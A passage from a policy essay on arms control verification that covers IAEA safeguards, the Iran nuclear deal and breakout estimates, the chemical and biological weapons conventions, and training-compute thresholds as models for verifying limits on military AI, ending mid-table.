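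Some visible differences reassure a rival more than others. When the US Air Force fitted B-52G bombers with cruise missiles, it added a rounded fairing where the wing meets the body so that Soviet satellites could identify them. However, the Air Force could still have converted a bomber without the fairing into a missile carrier with some work. Removing an ability gives a rival more assurance than labelling it, but requires the owner to give up more. For AI, the nearest equivalent is single-purpose hardware such as Aegis.

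The Senate never ratified SALT II, though the American and Soviet governments said for some years that they would abide by it. When Reagan decided to stop observing it, the breach was easy to identify. On 28 November 1986 the United States deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles, exceeding the treaty's combined ceiling of 1,320 for such bombers and multiple-warhead missiles.

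## Nuclear safeguards and Iran's enrichment

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to build or acquire them, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and get help with it. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. For all other states, whether an enrichment plant is legal depends on what the state intends to use it for. But the inspectors who check compliance mainly track quantities of uranium and plutonium, and spend little time on intentions.

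### Testing a purpose by counting

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the IAEA's model for its agreements with NPT members that have no nuclear weapons. Under these agreements, a state accepts a system of accounting and inspection, which the agency calls safeguards, for all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The only purpose of safeguards is to verify that none of this material goes into nuclear explosives.

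The breach that inspectors look for is "diversion". According to *Diversion and non compliance* (2022), this has only its ordinary meaning of turning something to a different purpose. Nobody can measure a change of purpose, so the model agreement turns the question into one about quantities. Each state keeps books on the nuclear material in defined zones, and inspectors compare the books with their own measurements:

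*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

A state must explain any shortfall in nuclear material that measurement error can't account for. Safeguards under the model agreement are meant to detect diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so such a shortfall is a problem whatever the explanation, and inspectors don't have to show that missing plutonium went into a bomb. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, by contrast, the United States had to argue about what the radar was for.

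The agency also had to decide how much missing material should cause concern, and it measures this in significant quantities. The IAEA glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The glossary also estimates each material's conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn it into bomb parts, on the pessimistic assumption that everything else is already built and tested. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that detection time, the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery, should roughly match conversion time.

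| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused compounds such as oxides | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

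For the most dangerous material, the agency could meet its detection goal and still be three weeks too late. Measurement error can also hide missing material. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, up to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could go missing unnoticed. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as bookkeeping.

When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections, it works out the routes by which a state could technically obtain bomb material. According to the IAEA glossary, this analysis "does not involve judgements about a State's intention to pursue any such path". Two states with the same reactors have the same routes to a bomb, even if one is a friendly democracy and the other is suspected of cheating.

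Bookkeeping, however accurate, cannot reveal material that a state never declared. This large gap became obvious in 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency will conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities only if the state has accepted the protocol. This conclusion is about purpose, but the agency reaches it by finding no sign of missing or hidden material.

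### Uranium for submarines

The IAEA's older rules, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, oblige the agency to ensure that its assistance doesn't further "any military purpose". The NPT is more permissive. It forbids nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear technology, such as submarine reactors.

Paragraph 14 of the model agreement covers military uses of nuclear material other than explosives. Its drafters had naval propulsion in mind, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. A state that wants to use safeguarded material this way must tell the agency, declare that it won't make explosives from the material, and make clear that it hasn't promised elsewhere to use it only peacefully. The state and the agency then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. During that time,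 the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency has to agree to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. Its agreement can't involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". According to VCDNP, the agency's head originally proposed requiring approval from its 35-state Board of Governors, but the final version of the paragraph doesn't mention the Board. Other states would learn how much uranium had left the system and in what form, but would have to rely on that state's own account for the rest.

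No state has used paragraph 14 yet, and Australia will probably be the first. Under the AUKUS pact, Britain and the United States will help it acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s. In a paper that the IAEA circulated in 2025, critics objected that this would transfer large amounts of weapon-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons, outside safeguards. The UK government's *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025) replied that the NPT's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion and that Australia would not seek nuclear weapons.

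Although the critics are right about the material and the partners about the treaty, it is still unclear how much the IAEA will be able to check. In June 2026 Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna reported that talks with the agency were continuing, including on how to define the accounting zone and how to inspect the new facilities. The partners have bound themselves not to transfer any nuclear material until an arrangement exists. An earlier statement by the mission said the agency's head will then send the arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", so the Board may still get a say.

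Brazil is also negotiating, under its safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and the two countries' joint inspection agency. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, calls the planned arrangements "special procedures". Brazil's case is harder than Australia's because Brazil plans to enrich uranium and make the fuel itself, which leaves more points at which material could go missing. Australia is due to receive its reactors as sealed units that never need refuelling, and removing fuel from one would be difficult to hide. InDepthNews expects the two arrangements to set the precedent for any later applicant, perhaps Japan or South Korea.

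Paragraph 14 is the closest thing in arms control to a rule for allowing a military use of a dual-use technology, but it has little track record. More than fifty years after writing it, governments are still working out how to apply it to nuclear-powered submarines. Its first likely user is also a state that few governments seriously suspect of wanting a bomb.

### What the 2015 deal limited

Few governments gave Iran the same benefit of the doubt. Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, and has always said that its nuclear programme is peaceful. But it secretly built an enrichment plant at Fordow, whose existence became public in 2009. According to Iran Watch, a website that tracks the country's weapons programmes, the IAEA also found that Iran had run a coordinated weapons programme until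 2003.

The purpose of uranium enrichment is especially hard to judge. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent. Centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, can enrich it to either level, so the same plant could make reactor fuel or bomb material.

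In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) repeats Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons, but most of its nuclear provisions limit what Iran could have and do.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent uranium-235 | 15 years |
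| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1, for production at Natanz | 10 years |
| Location | All enrichment at Natanz, none at Fordow | 15 years |
| Plutonium | No reprocessing of used fuel to extract it | 15 years |

Iran also agreed to fill the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete and rebuild the reactor so that it would not produce weapon-grade plutonium in normal operation.

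The limits on enrichment applied even to peaceful uses. Iran could not enrich uranium for its research reactor in Tehran, which runs on fuel enriched to almost 20 percent, even though nobody disputed that the reactor had civilian uses. If Iran failed to find a commercial supplier, the other parties would provide the uranium in lots of about 5 kg, each only after inspectors had verified that the previous lot had gone into fuel or medical targets.

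The deal allowed exceptions based on purpose for equipment that can help develop a bomb, such as certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras. Iran could use this equipment for non-nuclear work if a commission of the deal's parties approved and the work was monitored. This exception was much safer than the one for space-tracking radars, which a radar's owner could claim on its own.

Inspectors could visit Natanz every day and install instruments that measured enrichment continuously. They could also follow uranium from the ore mills for 25 years and track the main moving parts of centrifuges for 20. To cheat, Iran would have needed a secret plant and secret supplies of uranium and centrifuges.

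For suspicious sites elsewhere, the deal gave Iran and the agency 14 days to settle a request for access, the commission another 7, and Iran then 3 days to comply. Requests could not aim at interfering with Iranian military activities. Uranium work leaves traces that are hard to clean up even in 24 days, but software leaves no such traces. The deal also forbade Iran to use computer models to simulate a nuclear explosion, but that clause provides no way to check compliance.

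### Working out breakout time

The caps were meant to keep Iran about a year from having enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. This is what most people mean by Iran's breakout time, and it is simple to estimate:

*breakout time = enrichment work needed for one bomb ÷ enrichment work the centrifuges do in a year*

Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). Iran Watch assumes that a bomb needs 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent and that an IR-1 centrifuge does about 0.8 SWU a year. At that rate, the 5,060 permitted IR-1s do about 4,050 SWU a year. The advanced centrifuges that Iran had running in May 2025 could do about 49,500. Dividing the work needed for a bomb by each capacity gives the minimum times below, which exclude time spent rearranging the machines.

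| Starting material | Work for one bomb | With the 5,060 permitted IR-1s | With the advanced machines of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 3,893 SWU | 11.5 months | 29 days |
| Uranium enriched up to 5 percent | 1,197 SWU | 3.5 months | 9 days |
| Uranium enriched up to 60 percent | 112 SWU | 10 days | Less than a day |

Enriching uranium to 5 percent takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 60 percent takes 97 percent of that work. A cap on centrifuges alone would therefore have achieved little if Iran had been free to stockpile enriched uranium.

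The permitted stockpile held about 200 kg of uranium, less than 40 percent of what a bomb would require at that level of enrichment. If Iran had used the stockpile first and then switched to natural uranium, breakout would have taken about nine months, using Iran Watch's assumption that a bomb needs 18 kg of uranium-235. Using the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg, it would have taken about 13 months. The year of warning therefore depended partly on how much uranium a bomb was assumed to need, but other governments would have had months to react under any plausible assumption.

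The type of centrifuge mattered as much as the number. An IR-6 does about eight times the work of an IR-1, so the deal specified which types Iran could build and test, and how many. The Bipartisan Policy Center objected that Iran could start building IR-6 and IR-8 machines from the eighth year, which would give it a "surge capacity" of advanced centrifuges once the early limits ended. The deal slowed this by allowing at most 200 of each type a year, without rotors until year ten, but the criticism was fair because the year of warning was always going to shrink as the limits expired.

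### How the limits ended

The Obama administration estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it. IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. In 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent.

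Inspectors measured and reported each breach, and Iran announced most of them in advance, so failed verification didn't cause this collapse. But in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops. After that, inspectors could still measure the uranium at declared plants but no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent by mid-June 2025. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* described breakout time as near zero, since Iran could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb within days. It added that inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants and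 would have noticed if Iran had done so.

American intelligence agencies gave a longer estimate because they included the time needed to build a bomb as well as produce the uranium. They thought Iran could do both in three to six months, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*. Whether Iran intended to build a bomb was a separate question. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist quoted in Scientific American, saw no evidence that Iran was close to a weapon. However, Iran Watch notes that in mid-2024 the American agencies dropped their longstanding assessment that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.

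Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Afterwards, American agencies estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. Israel's assessment differed, which CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributes partly to the two countries' different doctrines and tolerance for risk. Rival states can agree on a measurement and still disagree about when it justifies an attack.

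The same problem came up in February 2026, when Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff warned that Iran was about a week from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, The Washington Times (2026) reported. American agencies still estimated that a finished bomb would take nine months to a year. A week was roughly right for the enrichment alone, if Iran could dig out its 60 percent uranium and had a working plant to enrich it further, but outsiders did not know whether it could do the first or had the second. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. In May, Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026) reported that the estimate was still nine months to a year.

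The attacks also made the remaining uranium much harder to track. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement to restart inspections lasted from September to November. A year after the first strikes, the agency could not verify the size or location of the stockpile, or how many centrifuges Iran had. Inspectors have never visited one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, because Israel's attack began on the day they were due. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

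Diplomacy has so far failed to restore the count of Iran's enriched uranium. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a June 2026 memorandum that called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. That interim agreement was supposed to lead to nuclear talks but soon collapsed, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Trump said in November that the United States didn't need a deal. Inspectors visited only one site that autumn, the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

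The strikes on Iran are an awkward precedent for MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage to bring about inspections. They destroyed a great deal of equipment but ended most of the remaining inspections. Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021, so the strikes didn't start the decline, but a state whose declared sites have been bombed has an obvious reason to declare less.

### Could a limit on AI work the same way?

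Inspectors could enforce the Iranian caps because enriched uranium is a physical stock. If a kilogram leaves a plant, the plant's records no longer match what is there. A trained model can be copied, so stealing or hiding a copy leaves the original intact. Governments could count AI chips in much the same way as nuclear material, but a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. A centrifuge used for forbidden enrichment produces uranium that someone has to hide, while a chip can be used for forbidden research for a month and then return to sorting satellite images without leaving any physical product for inspectors to find.

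This would also make an AI version of paragraph 14 riskier than the original. Australia will eventually have to account for the uranium in its submarines, but a state that withdrew a data centre from inspection for military work could later return every chip and still keep whatever the chips had produced.

The route to a bomb is also well understood. Physics determines how much enrichment work a bomb requires, so negotiators could calculate how many centrifuges would leave a year of warning. The same calculation isn't possible for AI, because nobody knows how much more computing or research it would take to get from a model that writes good software to one that could disable a nuclear arsenal. An inspector can tell an IR-6 centrifuge from an IR-1, but better algorithms can reduce the amount needed without any visible change to the hardware.

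AI does worst on isolation from other military and civilian activities. Natanz enriched uranium and did little else. Iran's power station ran on Russian fuel, which didn't count towards the cap, so the limits didn't affect the country's electricity supply. Daily visits to Natanz also revealed little about Iran's armed forces. For these reasons, Vaynman and Volpe class nuclear technology as little integrated with other activities, although its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. State A's data centres, by contrast, hold its war plans and run its network defence. State A could move its AI research into separate buildings and open those to inspectors, but State B would then want to know what was running in State A's other data centres.

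## The chemical and biological weapons treaties

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons define a weapon partly by its purpose, whereas nuclear inspectors test a state's purpose indirectly, by counting its uranium and plutonium. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both contain a general purpose criterion, a clause that bans an agent unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose. The term is unrelated to general-purpose AI models. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors to check compliance, so the biological treaty is the best available test of what a purpose-based criterion can achieve without inspections.

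### Weapons defined by their purpose

Under the chemical treaty, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The treaty lists four such purposes. The two civilian ones are peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine, and law enforcement, which includes riot control. The other two let armed forces use toxic chemicals to develop protection against chemical weapons, such as a little nerve agent to test gas masks, and for any military purpose that doesn't depend on poisoning people, such as fuelling rockets.

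Toxic chemicals are prohibited by default, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out, so a state must be able to match every one it holds to one of the four purposes. The types and quantities must also suit that purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, an Indian government guide to the treaty, explains that this second, objective test protects against abuse of the first. For example, a laboratory could plausibly claim to need five grams of sarin to test gas masks, but not fifty tonnes.

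The biological treaty uses a similar formula. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" ("prophylactic" means preventing disease). A separate clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes.

The negotiators of the chemical treaty chose a purpose clause over a closed list of banned agents. They wanted the treaty to keep up with science, according to *Preventing chemical weapons as sciences converge* (Crowley, Shang and Dando, 2018), which quotes an earlier analysis that "even toxic chemicals whose existence is not yet known are covered". The purpose clause also let industry keep using toxic chemicals. The world makes and uses more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, and armies used the same gas as a weapon in the First World War. A list would have had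 to either ban chlorine, an essential chemical, or leave a known weapon legal.

The wider wording mattered in March 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a novichok, a type of Soviet-designed nerve agent. Novichoks weren't on any of the lists that guide the treaty's inspectors, but the attack was still illegal because it served no permitted purpose. The treaty's members added novichoks to the lists in November 2019. UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, questions whether the change solved the underlying compliance problems or only hid them for a while.

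The exemption for law enforcement has caused the most argument. The treaty lets police use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre with a mist of two powerful anaesthetics, and 125 of the 900 hostages died. In 2018 an American ambassador, quoted by Crowley and colleagues, warned that some states might be developing such chemicals for war while "cloaking their efforts as legitimate activities such as law enforcement". In December 2021 the treaty's members voted by a large majority to declare that law enforcement doesn't justify spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system.

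### How the chemical treaty checks purpose

The chemical treaty backs up its purpose clause with checks that resemble a capability limit. An annex sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 includes key ingredients of chemical weapons that have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors check, but they don't define what the treaty bans.

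States may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only within the limits set out in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

| Where | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | All four | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in a year |
| One main small-scale facility | All four | No reaction vessel above 100 litres, no more than 500 litres in total (ignoring very small vessels), and no continuous production |
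| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg a year |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each |
| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each, with no declaration or inspection |

A state must describe each declared facility in detail, give 180 days' notice before a new one starts work, and report every year how much of each agent it made and what it used the agent for. At the main facility, inspectors mostly check that the country stays under its one-tonne ceiling. At the others, they check that the quantities fit the declared purpose. The rules are stricter for defence than for medicine, because a medical laboratory can make a few grams without declaring them and a laboratory doing protective work can't.

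The one-tonne ceiling is effective because chemical warfare uses agents in bulk. Crowley and colleagues report that by 2018 the OPCW had overseen the destruction of 69,750 tonnes of agents, more than 96 percent of what states had declared. One tonne is far too little for large-scale chemical warfare but ample for testing gas masks, so a state with honest intentions gives up very little by accepting the limit. One tonne is also enough for many assassinations, a risk the treaty does not remove.

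Inspectors can check much less than the treaty bans. Chlorine isn't on any of the treaty's schedules, and The Trench notes that industry handles too much of it for any inspection system to track. In January 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, almost five years after the attack had killed its victims. Crowley and colleagues add that inspectors visit only a small fraction of the plants that don't make weapons agents but could.

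Undeclared stocks are another gap. The OPCW certified in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons, six months before the Salisbury nerve agent attack. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* allows a member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The Trench observes that Russia tends to emphasize the schedules over the general purpose criterion. If other states accepted that reading, a new poison would be legal until states added it to the schedules.

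### The Soviet programme behind a civilian agency

The biological treaty has no schedules, no numerical limits and no inspectors. Each state decides for itself how much of a germ it needs for protective work. Members can consult each other about their suspicions or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. A member of the British Parliament saw the weakness early and asked the government to restore a provision for automatic UN investigations when a state complained of a biological attack (Hansard, 1971). The minister replied that the agreed draft came from a Soviet text.

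The Soviet Union then broke the treaty. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian agency for vaccines and medicines. Its scientists developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, and it prepared factories to produce some of them in bulk. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in buildings that could be used for ordinary medical work, and sometimes were.

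In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The American government suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory and raised the matter in 1980, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States could accuse the Soviet Union of violating the treaty but had no right under it to inspect the site. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and researchers later showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

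Western governments learned the most about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, where they saw large fermenters and chambers for testing airborne germs. Their hosts said the work was defensive. The visitors didn't believe them, but a country could also use such chambers to develop protection for its soldiers against airborne anthrax.

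The treaty failed to reassure Soviet scientists too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, said he had believed the Americans were cheating as well until he toured American sites in December 1991. His account deserves some caution because he gave it after moving to the United States. If it is accurate, a short tour convinced him that the Americans were complying, after two decades of their promises had failed to do so.

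### The failed inspection protocol

In September 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to negotiate measures to strengthen it (Dando and Whitby, 2025). By July 2001 they had a 218-page draft protocol, which combined declarations of relevant sites, routine visits and investigations of suspicious activity. Its supporters wanted any government that was thinking about cheating to be less confident that it could keep the work secret, though they didn't expect inspectors to find every weapon. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July. By then, more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had endorsed it as the basis for a final decision, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* by Pearson, Dando and Sims.

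The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in a speech reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He argued that the draft copied the chemical treaty, which relies on features that biology lacks. Relatively few plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and those ingredients are so toxic and corrosive that the plants need recognizable equipment. Inspectors can visit them all regularly, and any undeclared plant is itself suspicious. But the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant biological sites, and they changed frequently. Inspectors would have seen an almost random sample, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat.

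Mahley also feared that the protocol would expose American secrets. A company's production capacity can reveal its market and profits, and the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks. Narrow declarations would let a cheating country hide work at sites it didn't have to declare, while declarations broad enough to cover all biodefence would make the risk to American secrets "truly unbearable". Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone. Mahley also complained that some countries wanted to use the protocol to end export controls on biotechnology.

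Colin Powell, by then Secretary of State, said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's biological weapons policy, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. They also report that the United States was the only country at the talks that didn't support the protocol.

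Mahley was convincing about the number of sites, but he held the protocol to a higher standard than its supporters did. A random visit can worry a cheat even if it is unlikely to catch one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) attributes the protocol's failure partly to ordinary political disputes over trade secrets, biodefence and export controls, which the physical nature of biotechnology made harder to settle.

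The members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on most of the group's draft report by late August 2026, but the passage on verification covers only what future talks might discuss. The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) schedules the group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, after which its mandate ends. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates already wonder whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. Choosing it would mean falling back on a conduct rule against using these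 weapons.

### Biodefence that looked like weapons work

Six weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, The New York Times disclosed three secret American projects. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) summarizes the projects and the official reasons for them, and the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, identifies the agencies behind them.

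| Agency | Project | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | A small germ factory in Nevada, built from commercial parts, that made only harmless substitutes | To learn how easily others could build one and whether it would give itself away |
| Central Intelligence Agency | A working model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse, to see how well it spread its contents | The agency feared that the bomb was for sale |
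| Defense Intelligence Agency | A plan to make a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly developed | To test whether the American vaccine worked against it |

The White House said that the work fully complied with the treaty, and the Pentagon said that government lawyers had reviewed it. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called this reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

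The treaty's text partly supports each side. The third project was the easiest to defend, because testing a vaccine is a protective purpose and takes only a little anthrax. The bomb was the hardest, because the treaty's exemption for protective work covers germs and toxins but not weapons or delivery equipment. The CIA's defenders therefore had to argue that a bomb without a fuse, built for study, wasn't designed for hostile purposes at all.

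*United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* distinguishes this sort of "threat assessment" from work on detectors, air filters and emergency training, which is plainly benign. It describes a wide grey area between permitted defence and forbidden offence. People tend to judge a project in that area by what they already think of the country behind it. Western visitors to Biopreparat found its test chambers for airborne germs sinister because they already distrusted the Soviet Union. This reasoning is circular when the research is also supposed to show whether the country can be trusted.

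A European official told Brugger that the United States would have been the first to object if another country had done such work, and that other states could now more easily pass off their own projects as biodefence. American allies said little in public. According to the Acronym Institute, they were privately angry but held back out of sympathy after the attacks of 11 September. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations, thought marginal violations rarely become big issues unless some government has another reason to pursue them.

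The purpose clause still has some force without inspectors. On the day he rejected the protocol, Mahley told reporters that all 143 members were still bound not to have biological weapons and to punish anyone who made them (USINFO, 2001). Biological weapons haven't spread as widely as many commentators feared, and CBW Events (2026) gives the treaty a major share of the credit. Part of the reason must also be that germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side.

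A shared definition also gives governments a basis for accusing and punishing violators. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). But governments have usually needed a defector, a leak or a victim before they could make such a case, and waiting for one is too risky for those who fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead through AI.

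### A defensive exemption for AI

Any agreement on military AI would probably exempt defence, and the exemption would raise the same difficulty as the anthrax project. Testing a network against AI attackers requires an AI that can attack, just as testing a vaccine requires the germ. The problem is worst for automated AI research. A government that wanted to know how soon a rival could automate AI research would learn the most by trying to do it first. To outsiders, this threat assessment would look like a bid for dominance, and if it succeeded, it could give the government the same lead as a deliberate bid.

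Mahley's point about the number of sites applies less to AI, because the largest training clusters are easy to spot and, as Daley notes, depend on a concentrated supply chain. This makes them more like chemical plants than biology laboratories, although their mix of civilian and military work is closer to that of biology laboratories.

The chemical treaty lets states make the most dangerous agents for defence, in small declared quantities at declared places. An AI agreement could likewise confine a dangerous model to one site and a limited number of chips. This would offer less protection, because a state can copy a finished model and run it on every chip it has, whereas it would have to manufacture more nerve agent to build an arsenal. The rules on notice would be easier to adapt. A state that wanted to build an attacking model for defensive tests could tell its rival half a year in advance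 what it was building and where, as it would for a new nerve agent laboratory. The rival would still have to find out whether there was also an undeclared project.

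## Limits on training compute

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the most dangerous agents by weight. AI models can't be weighed, but developers can add up the compute used to train them, and laws and treaty proposals now usually use that total as a proxy for capability. A compute threshold ignores a model's purpose and reflects its capabilities only indirectly.

### Why governments count operations

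Training compute is simple to estimate:

*training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × training time*

The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running at half their top speed would take about eight months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival that knows roughly how many chips a site holds can therefore estimate the largest training run possible there without learning anything about the model.

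Compute is also easy to calculate before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. A developer can add up the operations in the planned training run.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how this convenience turned into policy. Researchers at Baidu and OpenAI found that models improved predictably as developers increased model size, data and compute. Others reported "emergent abilities" that large models had and smaller ones lacked, which encouraged officials to fear that a rival might suddenly cross a threshold. In 2020 the policy scholar Ben Buchanan argued that compute gave the United States more lasting leverage than data, because advanced chip production is so concentrated. Gupta and Reddie object that officials then began to treat compute, a bottleneck for leading research, as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

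Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, still calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. That is reasonable for models built at about the same time with similar methods, but much less so for models built years apart. This is a problem for a treaty, which has to last for years.

### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which used 10²⁶ FLOP to define "controlled models" and restricted their export. Four months later the department announced that it would rescind the framework. These rules used training compute to determine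 which models they covered, but did not prohibit training models above the thresholds.

Some proposed treaties would limit training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical limits. The strictest of the four is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI. The other three are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

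| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
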